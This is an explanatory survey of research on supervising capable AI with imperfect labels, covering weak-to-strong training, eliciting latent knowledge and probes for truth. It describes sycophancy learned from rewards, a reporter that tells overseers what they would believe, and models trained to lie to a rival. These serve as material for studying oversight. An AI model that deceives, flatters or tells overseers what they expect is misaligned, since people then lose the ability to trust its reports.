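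Suppose two raters judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, they also both accept the true claim. Accepting both claims is a contradiction, so their shared error rate must be at least 6%. In the other four, they both accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks the same as agreement on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a higher minimum from the ratings alone.

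One study tested 15 language models in pairs and adjusted for their tendency to answer "yes". On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were wrongly accepted, but contradictions alone could prove only 2% to 11%. Checking for contradictions is least effective for raters trained to answer consistently, because they rarely contradict themselves even when they are wrong.

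## Does a strong model copy the mistakes of a weaker supervisor?

Ratings alone cannot reveal a mistake that every rater shares, but a model that already knows something about the task can also use that knowledge. In experiments where a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels, the strong model usually copied some of the weaker model's mistakes and avoided others. It copied more when the mistakes followed a simple pattern. When researchers added the weaker model's answer to the text of each item, the strong model did no better than the weaker one.

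### Training GPT-4 on a small model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how well people could train a model more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for the person, they used a small language model:

1. They fine-tuned the small model on half of a dataset, using the true labels. This was the supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled the other half, and they fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. This was the student.
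3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on true labels, to see how well it could have done. Its accuracy was the ceiling.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. A student that is only as accurate as its supervisor scores 0%, and one that does as well as it would have with true labels scores 100%.

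The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train originally as the smallest. Students were more accurate than their supervisors in almost every setting, but the size of the gain depended on the task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language datasets with two possible labels | Above 20% even for very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
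| Finding the best move in a chess puzzle | Close to 0% with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the two models were closer in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

In chess, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without any fine-tuning. Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the one that supervised it, helped in chess but made little or no difference on the other tasks. The weak result for chatbot replies matters most for current practice, because developers train reward models on exactly this task. (The "true" labels there were people's own choices, so they contained human errors too.)

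The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiment with two public models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The student did better than the supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement.

### How many mistakes the student copied

A student can have a positive PGR and still copy many of its supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor labels 100 test items and gets 70 right. The student gets 66 of those 70 right, repeats 18 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes, and gets the other 12 items right. Its accuracy is 78%, so with a ceiling of 90% its PGR is 40%.

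The two models in this example agree on 84 items, but the supervisor got only 70 right, so the student repeated at least 14 of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found the same sign of copying in all three tasks, where agreement was consistently high and often well above the supervisor's accuracy. But agreement can overstate copying, because the student might have got some of those items wrong even if it had been trained on true labels.

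The student also copied more of the supervisor's mistakes as training went on. When it was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. The student had not yet seen any item twice, so it must have been learning a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorising individual labels.

Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR on the language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires true labels, or held-out noisy labels if the noise is symmetric. The supervisor's held-out labels contain the same patterns of errors as its training labels, so a student that copies those errors scores well on them. When Burns and colleagues used the supervisor's held-out labels to decide when to stop, the PGR was still about 10 points below the best possible.

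Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit the labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that one language model's errors may be hard for another to reproduce, at least with limited data. The largest student was GPT-4, so the trend may not hold for current models, which are far more capable.

A student that repeats its supervisor's wrong answers can still contain information about the right ones. Burns and colleagues used true labels to train linear classifiers on the models' internal activations. These classifiers reached 72% accuracy on the original large models and 78% on models fine-tuned with the supervisor's labels, so training on the flawed labels had made the right answers easier to extract. Fully fine-tuning the large models on true labels gave 82%.

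### Letting the student disagree

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a "confidence loss", which trains the student partly on its own answers. For each item, the student aims for a mixture of two values:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's current answer

The supervisor's label is a probability, while the student's answer is rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives an item a 30% chance of being positive and the student gives it 80%. Ordinary training pulls the student down towards 30%. If α is 0.75 and the student's answer rounds to 1, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, and the student keeps its answer.

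The value of α started at zero, so the student at first learned only from the supervisor's labels. The value then rose over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The cut-off for rounding was set so that half of each batch counted as positive, which suited these datasets because their two classes were about equally common.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student also agreed with the supervisor less often, mostly because it copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few settings, agreement fell below the student's accuracy. Since there were only two possible labels, this means the student repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

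The confidence loss also reinforces the student's own mistakes, so it should help only when the student's confident answers are better than the supervisor's. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students and did not help on some datasets. In EleutherAI's tests, which used smaller models, it beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant.

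Many other methods did not reliably help. Burns and colleagues saw no improvement from a loss function designed for noisy labels, from stronger penalties on complex rules, or from updating only a small part of the network. EleutherAI found no consistent improvement from relabelling the training data with the student's own predictions or from removing the 10% of items where a simple classifier disagreed most with the supervisor.

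### The same number of mistakes, but of different kinds

The experiments so far used whatever mistakes a small model happened to make. Burns and colleagues also controlled the mistakes directly, which tests more clearly whether a student copies systematic errors and averages out random ones.

In the first test, both supervisor and student were linear classifiers that answered science questions using a language model's internal features. The supervisor could use only some of the features and the student all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's rule exactly.

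| Source of the labels | What the student learned |
|---|---|
| A supervisor with fewer features | Little improvement on the supervisor, with most of its mistakes copied |
| True labels, with enough random flips to match that supervisor's accuracy | Much higher accuracy than the labels |
| A supervisor with 300 features, plus random flips | Roughly the accuracy of that supervisor before the flips |

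In the last row, training removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, although both were in the same set of labels.

The second test fine-tuned language models on three datasets. Burns and colleagues started with true labels and flipped some of them, always matching the error rate of a real supervisor. They compared six ways of placing the errors:

- on the items that the real supervisor got wrong
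- on random items
- on the longest items
- on the shortest items
- on the items where a strong model trained on true labels was least confident
- on the items that this strong model got right with the most confidence

The PGR varied greatly between these sets of labels, even though they were all equally accurate. With random errors, the student often kept improving throughout training. With the real supervisor's errors, it often improved at first and then began to copy them. It copied errors on the longest items much sooner, probably because length is easy to detect. The second-to-last set places errors where the strong model's knowledge is weakest, and the last set places them where it is strongest. Oyen and colleagues found that errors on the clearest items do the most damage, which suggests that the last set should be more harmful, though their experiment used a small network trained from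 scratch.

In the third test, Burns and colleagues made copying as easy as possible by adding the supervisor's opinion to every item, with words such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match the labels perfectly by repeating the opinion.

| Training method | Usual average PGR | Average PGR with the opinion in the item |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 20% | 0.2% |
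| With the confidence loss | about 80% | 4.6% |

The student was still a strong model that could have learned the task, but it did almost no better than its supervisor. The added sentence works like the clinic's stamp in the scan example. The confidence loss still helped noticeably on a few tasks.

Burns and colleagues also tested what happens when a supervisor can label only easy items. They trained models on easy chess puzzles, selected by difficulty rating. Models trained on puzzles rated up to 900 or 1,200 often improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2,000, they did about as well as before training or slightly worse, even though all the training labels were correct.

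### Why a student can leave some mistakes behind

With unlimited data and a student flexible enough to learn any rule, ordinary training should produce a perfect copy of the supervisor, including its mistakes. Whenever errors depend on the item, the labels alone are not enough to identify which labels are wrong. The student can correct the supervisor's mistakes only if something keeps it from matching the labels.

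*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups the earlier explanations into three. The student may be able to represent more than the supervisor, its training may penalise complex rules differently, or its training may stop before it has learned all the mistakes. The paper also studies a simple kind of linear regression in which none of these applies, because both models can learn the same set of rules and the student is trained to the end without a penalty.

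#### Correctly labelled neighbours

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses a crude supervisor to explain how a strong model can correct its supervisor's mistakes. The supervisor labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse is true. It could therefore mislabel a favourable review of a film about a horrible crime.

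A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly. But suppose the student works from a summary of each review's meaning and gives similar answers to reviews with similar meanings. Many favourable reviews resemble the one about the crime film but don't contain "horrible", or contain "incredible" more often. If the student calls the crime film review negative, it will probably call some of these correctly labelled reviews negative too. It would then disagree with more of the labels overall, so training favours the right answer.

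Lang and colleagues measure how well the neighbours are connected with a number c. If c is 0.85, for example, a group containing 60% of the correctly labelled reviews must have neighbours among at least 51% of the wrongly labelled ones. (This applies only to large enough groups of a kind that the student's answers can produce.) For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, they prove under certain conditions that

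student's error ≤ student's disagreement with the supervisor + α(1 − 1.5c)

where α is now the supervisor's error rate. When c is zero, this says only that the student's error cannot exceed its disagreement with the supervisor plus the supervisor's own error. When c is above two thirds, the last term is negative, and the student can be more accurate than the supervisor.

They tested the theory on real film reviews, with a tighter version of the bound. The student was a linear classifier that used a pretrained model's representation of each review. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs.

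| | Truly negative reviews | Truly positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Connection between neighbours, c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Supervisor's error | 11% | 33% |
| Student's disagreement with the supervisor | 12% | 29% |
| Upper bound on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. Its overall disagreement with the supervisor would not have shown this difference.

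#### Mistakes that the student cannot represent

A second theory is simplest to apply to numerical predictions. Suppose a supervisor estimates the values of three flats, and the student can only learn rules in which each extra room adds the same amount to the value.

| Rooms | True value | Supervisor's estimate | Student's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| 2 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| 3 | 30 | 32 | 31 |

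The student's estimates are the closest that a straight-line rule can come to the supervisor's. The supervisor's errors are +2, −1 and +2, or an overestimate of 1 for every flat plus a zigzag of +1, −2 and +1. A straight-line rule can reproduce the overestimate but not the zigzag. The average squared error is 3 for the supervisor and 1 for the student. The improvement of 2 equals the average squared difference between the two sets of estimates, which theorists call the misfit.

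Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a general version:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The proof uses Pythagoras's theorem. The rules that the student could learn are like points on a flat surface, with the supervisor's rule above it. Training moves the student to the point on the surface directly below the supervisor. If the true rule also lies on the surface, the supervisor, the student and the truth form a right-angled triangle. The squared distance from the supervisor to the truth then equals the squared distance from the supervisor to the student (the misfit) plus the squared distance from the student to the truth (the student's error).

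The result is attractive because a developer can measure the misfit without true labels. But it assumes that the student finds the best rule in its set, that the set contains the true rule, and that the set is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two rules in the set is also in the set. Charikar and colleagues allow for small departures from the first two conditions by adding error terms. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification.

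*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) objects that such theories assume the student can represent the truth but don't explain why a gain usually requires a larger student. In the example of the flats, a more flexible student would have copied the zigzag too. Charikar and colleagues answer that a strong model differs mainly in how well it represents the data. A pretrained model's representation may make the true rule simple to express and the supervisor's mistakes awkward to express. EleutherAI describes this as a contest between the labels, which favour the supervisor's rule, and the student's initial bias towards the true one. On this view, more training on the same supervisor's labels should lead to more copying, as Burns and colleagues observed.

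#### Equally accurate supervisors, different students

Li and Cai split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, which it inherits in full, and a part that training filters out. They also count the error that the student would make even with true labels. Suppose that error is 2, and two supervisors each have an average squared error of 5, made up of one part of 4 and another of 1.

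| | Student cannot represent the large part | Student can represent only the large part |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 5 | 5 |
| Error that the student inherits | 1 | 4 |
| Student's error with true labels | 2 | 2 |
| Student's total error | 3 | 6 |

One student improves on its supervisor and the other does worse, although both supervisors are equally accurate. Picking the most accurate supervisor can therefore be a mistake. In a simulation, the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was only 0.34 when supervisors' errors had a structure, compared with 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions.

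A developer without true labels may also be unable to tell which case applies. Li and Cai construct two possible truths that fit the same unlabelled data, supervisors and students. Under one, training on a certain supervisor's labels reduces the error by 3, and under the other it increases the error by 1.

Their theory covers squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, and all their experiments use synthetic data. Fully fine-tuning a language model doesn't satisfy the linear assumption. Still, Burns and colleagues' test with science questions fits the same account. In that test, the student could represent everything its supervisor could, and it copied most of the supervisor's mistakes.

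### When supervisor and student already agree

Correction also depends on the student making different mistakes from its supervisor. If both would wrongly label the same review negative, training on the supervisor's label won't correct the student's answer, and the confidence loss will increase the student's confidence in it.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this with 12 pairs of models on 15 of the language tasks used by Burns and colleagues. They measured how similar each pair's answers were before training, adjusting for the agreement expected by chance given the models' accuracy. The more similar the pair, the less the student improved on its starting accuracy (a correlation of −0.85).

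Differences in accuracy explain much of this relationship. A supervisor that is far more accurate than the untrained student tends to give different answers from the student, and the student has more to learn from it. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for the difference in accuracy, the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.35. They could not test whether similarity itself reduces the gain, because they had no way to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

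| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |

These averages give a PGR of about 46%. Goel and colleagues also looked at the items that the supervisor got wrong but the model trained on true labels got right. The student answered 72% of these correctly and repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28%.

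The student may also have learned something new from the supervisor. It was right on 42% of the items that the supervisor got right and the model trained on true labels got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of it may be chance, however, because two training runs can label borderline items differently, and with only two labels, changing a wrong answer always makes it right.

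If models make more similar mistakes as they improve, a student will be able to correct fewer of its supervisor's mistakes. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and found that models from different developers made more similar mistakes in the more accurate groups. But they compared models of similar ability, and a supervisor and its student can differ widely in ability.

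### Why human mistakes may be easier to copy

The supervisors in these experiments stood in for people, and Burns and colleagues name two ways the comparison may be too optimistic.

One problem is that the student may already have seen the right answers. Its original training data probably included science questions like those in the tests, along with people's answers to them. If a future model knows things that no person understands, that knowledge would not come from such examples, and may be harder to bring out. To avoid this problem, Burns and colleagues tested image models that had learned from pictures without any labels. AlexNet, an older network that was 56.6% accurate, supervised simple classifiers built on two of these models.

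| Student | Accuracy with AlexNet's labels | Accuracy with true labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller gap (ResNet-50) | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| Larger gap (ViT-B/8) | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

The students still improved on their supervisor, so the gains on language tasks probably don't depend entirely on answers seen in advance.

The other concern is that human mistakes may be easier for a strong model to learn than a small model's mistakes. A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, which reflects their misconceptions and the ways they can be misled. It has had much less reason to learn how a particular small model goes wrong. Human mistakes may therefore be more like the opinion added to each item than like a small model's errors, and a strong student might learn to predict what people would say instead of what is true. Larger students, which tended to copy fewer mistakes,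 could then copy more.

Some human errors can also be predicted from an obvious cue. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives the example of sycophancy, where a simple rule such as agreeing with the user accounts for many of the ratings and is therefore attractive to learn. The supervisor's confidence matters too, especially if the student meets unfamiliar items. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Yu and colleagues in which confident but wrong labels could make a student's learning fail when the data changed.

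Burns and colleagues suggest testing directly whether their results hold for human supervisors by having third graders (about eight years old) label the data for a strong model.

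## Would a capable model learn what is true or what people would say?

A capable model could learn to predict either what is true or what people would say. Both fit the training labels equally well if people judge every item correctly, but what people would say fits better if they make predictable mistakes. In experiments, models trained to give wrong answers usually still contained information about the right ones, but many had also been trained on correct labels for similar questions.

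### Two models that give the same answers

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the problem with an imaginary building that protects a diamond. One part of an AI system, the predictor, forecasts what the building's camera will show if the system takes certain actions. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter by watching the videos and supplying the answers. The argument then goes as follows:

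1. The predictor can have information that people lack. If a thief is going to put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the predictor has to take account of the picture to forecast the video correctly.
2. The reporter could use the predictor's calculations in two ways. A direct translator answers from the predictor's information about the diamond itself. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that answer.
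3. When people can tell what happened, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer, so the label doesn't favour either.
4. When the video fools people in a predictable way, the label matches the human simulator's answer and not the direct translator's.
5. After training, the system may find actions that people can't follow. The direct translator would report a theft that the camera doesn't show, and the human simulator would report that the diamond is safe.

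Labels therefore favour the direct translator only if the people who provide them sometimes know more than the person being simulated would. Christiano and colleagues try several ways to get labels from people with this extra knowledge, such as having the person who planned a theft supply the label. In each case, they find that a better-informed human simulator could also match the new labels.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" mostly assumes that people make no mistakes, because it considers step 3 worrying enough. With perfect labels, the result depends on which rule the training algorithm finds more easily. The report also looks for training methods that work in the worst case, so it rejects any method that fails in even one plausible scenario. Its argument therefore shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not how likely this is. A model trained only on easy questions might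 still answer harder ones honestly.

### Why only predictable mistakes favour the human simulator

Suppose people label 1,000 videos and the predictor always has the right answer. The table shows how many labels each reporter would fail to match.

| Mistakes in the labels | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 30 random mistakes | 30 | 30 |
| 30 predictable mistakes | 30 | 0 |

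A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. It can't predict when a tired rater will press the wrong key, so it misses random mistakes just as often as the direct translator does. It may learn that raters are erratic on certain kinds of video and give less confident answers there, which would fit the labels slightly better. But if raters are right more often than not on those videos, its most likely answer will still be the true one.

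Training algorithms also tend to favour simpler rules. Suppose the human simulator is more complicated than the direct translator, and that this counts against it as much as 50 mismatched labels. If 3% of labels contain predictable mistakes, a set of 1,000 labels has 30, and training still favours the direct translator. A set of 10,000 has 300, and training favours the human simulator. In this example, the preference for the direct translator can outweigh a fixed number of predictable mistakes, but not a constant rate of them, because more data brings more mistakes.

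Christiano and colleagues similarly argue that if 10,000 labels are enough to train the direct translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is safe. Ordinary labelling has a much higher error rate. Even the majority labels that Wei and colleagues collected for small photographs were wrong 9% of the time, although some of those mistakes were random.

### Mistakes with a short description

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks mistakes in human feedback are a central obstacle to learning what people want. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of people's ratings has to predict these errors too, so a model that learns perfectly from the ratings learns a distorted version of what people want. A model can learn an error with a short description,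 such as "raters prefer longer answers", far more easily than a long list of unrelated slips.

Christiano and colleagues discuss an earlier version of this argument and consider the problem less fundamental than the tie in step 3. They see several promising ways to remove or tolerate errors in the data, but the tie would remain even if the data were perfect.

The label-noise experiments by Rolnick and colleagues seem at first to count against Yudkowsky. An error such as "label some of the 1s as 7s" has a very short description. If networks readily learned any error with a short description, accuracy should have fallen steadily as these errors became more common. Instead, accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label for a digit was almost as common as the right one.

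But in those experiments the right label was always at least as common as any wrong one. When the leading wrong digit became as common as the right digit, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%, roughly what choosing at random between the two would give. Oyen and colleagues made a wrong label more common than the right one for photographs, and accuracy fell to 12%. In both cases the network learned the label that raters gave most often.

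Yudkowsky's claim is about cases where that label is wrong. Such cases occurred in the studies by Beck and colleagues and by Recchia and colleagues, where most people gave the wrong answer on some kinds of item.

The way Rolnick and colleagues measured accuracy also hides some of what a network learns. They counted only its most likely answer. If raters label a fifth of the 1s as 7s, a network that fits the labels well gives "7" a probability of about 20% whenever it sees a 1. It has learned the error, but its top answer is still right. Chatbots often choose their words at random according to the model's probabilities, and a chatbot that did this would repeat the raters' mistake about a fifth of the time. (This doesn't explain everything in the experiments. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the right label was well ahead, perhaps because the networks had too little data.)

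The label-noise experiments therefore refute only the broad claim that any regular error makes a model's answers wrong. They don't test what happens when most raters are wrong about the same recognisable kind of item.

The weak-to-strong experiments come closer, because the supervisor was consistently wrong on particular items. The graphs that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues published for the language tasks give a rough estimate. If the supervisor gets 60 of 100 items right, the student agrees with it on about 90% of those 60 and about 70% of the other 40. The student then makes about 34 mistakes, 28 of which the supervisor also made.

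Copying may have caused fewer than 28 of the 34 mistakes, because the student might have made many of those 28 even with true labels. When Goel and colleagues left out most such cases, the student still repeated some of its supervisor's mistakes, but only about a quarter. Larger students copied less.

The experiment that added the supervisor's opinion to each item is better evidence for Yudkowsky's side. "Agree with the stated opinion" is about as short as the description of an error can be, and the student did almost no better than its supervisor.

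### Which rule is easier to learn?

A direct translator only has to connect each human concept, such as "diamond", to the predictor's way of representing it, while a human simulator has to include a model of how people reason. This suggests the translator should be simpler, but it gets more complicated the more the predictor's representation differs from people's.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while people see only how many cells are on in each large block and think in terms of moving objects. To report whether an object is present, the translator has to store that object's exact pattern of cells, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. The human simulator needs only a description of how the objects behave, which grows more slowly.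 If the objects are large enough, the human simulator is the simpler rule.

The same problem affects speed. A translator could be faster because it can look up what the predictor has already computed, while a human simulator has to work out what a person would think. But if the human reasoning is easy and the predictor is enormous, the lookup could take longer.

Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a human simulator could earn this reward without being any more truthful. It could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would find plausible, so its answers would vary with the state.

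#### What the model already knows

Language models have learned from a great deal of text before they are trained on feedback, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* suggests that this could help. If a model already has a clear concept of the intended behaviour, that behaviour may be the simplest explanation of the feedback, even if some of the feedback is wrong. In support, the paper cites another result from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, who found that the strong model recovered more of the right answers from its supervisor's flawed labels when they first trained it on unlabelled material from the task.

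But a model also learns from the same text what people believe and how they judge, so a human simulator wouldn't have to build its model of people from scratch. Christiano and colleagues think a reporter trained together with its predictor would almost inevitably reuse what the predictor has learned about people. Pretraining may therefore make both rules easier to learn, and it is hard to say in general which it helps more.

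*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* includes a small experiment on this. A seven-billion-parameter model judged whether a user's answers to one-digit sums were correct. Before this training, it wrongly accepted the user's answer on 47.4% of problems and was right on the rest. The researchers then trained it with a reward given partly for agreeing with the user, even when the user was wrong. In some runs, each problem came with a description of how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, the researchers told the models from those runs that the evaluator could not be swayed at all, a setting they had not been trained on.

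| Training | Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without a description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| With the description shuffled between problems | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| With the correct description | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages in the last row combine two different outcomes. The model learned to use the description in six of the nine runs and stayed sycophantic in the other three. In the successful runs, it judged sums much better once it had a stricter evaluator to satisfy. This is still a form of simulating a judge, so it gives true answers only where the model can work out what a better judge would say, which is easy for one-digit sums.

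#### How long training lasts

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites several studies finding that networks tend to learn simpler rules first. If the true rule is the simpler one for a particular model, the model should learn it early and pick up the raters' mistakes later. In the weak-to-strong experiments, the students' accuracy often rose and then fell, which fits this pattern. But if agreeing with people is the simpler rule, the model may learn that first, and stopping training early would not help.

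### Looking for the truth inside models trained to be wrong

Even if a model's answers match what people would say, its internal activations may contain information about what is true. Researchers look for this information with a probe, usually a simple linear classifier that takes the activations as input.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched for such information without labels by looking for a pattern in the activations that gave opposite values to a statement and its negation, as truth does. Across six models and ten sets of questions, this method was on average 4% more accurate than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when the models were prompted to give wrong answers. But a person's beliefs can be just as consistent as the truth, so consistency alone can't distinguish a direct translator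 from a human simulator.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and to make a particular systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". The mistakes were meant to be somewhat plausible. In one dataset, for example, Bob takes the largest city in a region to be its capital. In another, he thinks two sentences contradict each other if one contains a word like "not".

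They then trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranked a random true item above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

| Probe, tested on Bob's hard questions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained on Bob's own answers | 0.53 |
| Best method trained on Alice's easy questions | 0.79 |

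A probe trained and tested on correct answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87 on the hard ones, so the best method recovered about 75% of the gap. That method recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than those in its training data. The models therefore kept much of the information they needed to answer correctly, even when their outputs were systematically wrong.

Probes on a model's middle layers usually matched the truth, while those on later layers sometimes matched the wrong answer the model was about to give. In two of the datasets, the intended mistakes were hard for the models to learn, so their answers for Alice and Bob were about equally accurate.

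These results may be more encouraging than we should expect in the case Christiano and colleagues have in mind. Mallen and colleagues gave every model correct labels whenever Alice's name appeared, including on hard questions, so working out the right answer still helped the models match their labels. It would not help on a topic that people were wrong about in every context.

#### When the probe has to choose too

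Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe trained on Alice's questions could learn either the true answer or the model's output, because the two are the same on those questions. This is a small-scale version of the ambiguity between the direct translator and the human simulator, and Jayabahu (2026) tested it directly in *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

In Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives a model a secret, either 0 or 1. The model should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival. Jayabahu rewarded one model until it lied to the rival every time, then trained two kinds of probe to read the secret from the model's final layer and tested both on conversations with the rival.

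| Conversations used to train the probe | AUROC for the true secret |
|---|---|
| Only those with the ally | 0.006 |
| Those with the ally and the rival | 1.000 |

The probe trained only on the ally's conversations gave almost exactly the reverse of the truth. Although all its training labels were correct, it had learned the answer that the game called for instead of the secret. Someone who saw only its score might have concluded that the model no longer represented the truth, but the other probe found the truth in the same activations.

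The ally-only probe behaved differently in other models. Two of them always gave the rival the same answer, whatever the secret was, and in these the probe mostly followed the truth, scoring 0.82 and 0.97. Even small differences in the training data could change the result. On one version of the instructions, two probes were both perfect on the ally's conversations, but on the rival's, one scored 0.08 and the other, which had been trained on a different version of the instructions, scored 0.99.

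The game is much simpler than real questions. The secret is in the prompt, so the successful probe may only be detecting a stored copy of it. That probe also had about twice as many training examples. A linear probe is also far less flexible than a language model. Still, in a case where we know the truth, the experiment confirms step 3 of the argument, that perfectly correct labels can lead to opposite results on new items.

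Truth can also coincide with other properties of statements in the data used to train probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that true statements are often also more likely to be produced by the model and agreed with by its current persona. Many of the probes it tested failed to detect false statements from personas that contradict the facts. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) raises a similar concern that, because the labels come from people, a probe may learn how people label statements instead of what the model has learned about those statements.

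#### Does saying false things change what a model represents as true?

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to play historical characters such as Darwin. They used probes to measure how the model represented false claims that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible ether. They scaled the probes so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also challenged the model's false claims to see whether it would defend them.

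| Training | Shift towards "true" | False claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Longer training on the character's values and self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62% |
| Training that makes a model broadly misbehave | 0.28 | 56% |

The last row uses different false statements, and its shift is for claims about historical atrocities, so the comparison is only rough. After the simplest training, the model had learned what the character would say well enough to pass as them in 98% of tests, but the probe's readings of what was true hardly changed. Other kinds of training did change those readings, so we can't assume that a model will always keep a separate record of the truth. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes might be measuring something related to truth instead, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

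### Do models repeat common misconceptions?

Models can also pick up people's mistakes without any raters, because the text they learn from contains those mistakes. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you break a mirror, that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

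Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The smallest GPT-3's answer to the mirror question was only that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light and that you can't see anything if you smash it, while the largest model's answer was that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues suggested that larger models were better at imitating the text they had learned from, including the false beliefs in it. Larger models did better on similarly worded questions that didn't involve a misconception, which supports this explanation. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, also attributed the result to unwanted imitation.

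The 58% figure probably overstates how often the models repeated misconceptions in general. Lin and colleagues tested early questions on GPT-3, dropped those it consistently got right, and used the results to write the rest.

The trend with size has since reversed. In early 2025, the benchmark's creators introduced a version in which models choose between one true and one false answer. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that the highest-scoring models are now often the most capable. The best model in its comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably came close to human performance, and much more capable models have appeared since.

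Some of the scores may reflect clues in the answers. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a few simple rules could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without using the questions. The new version was made in response, but *judging by the cover* finds that surface features such as word count and negation still help identify its true answers.

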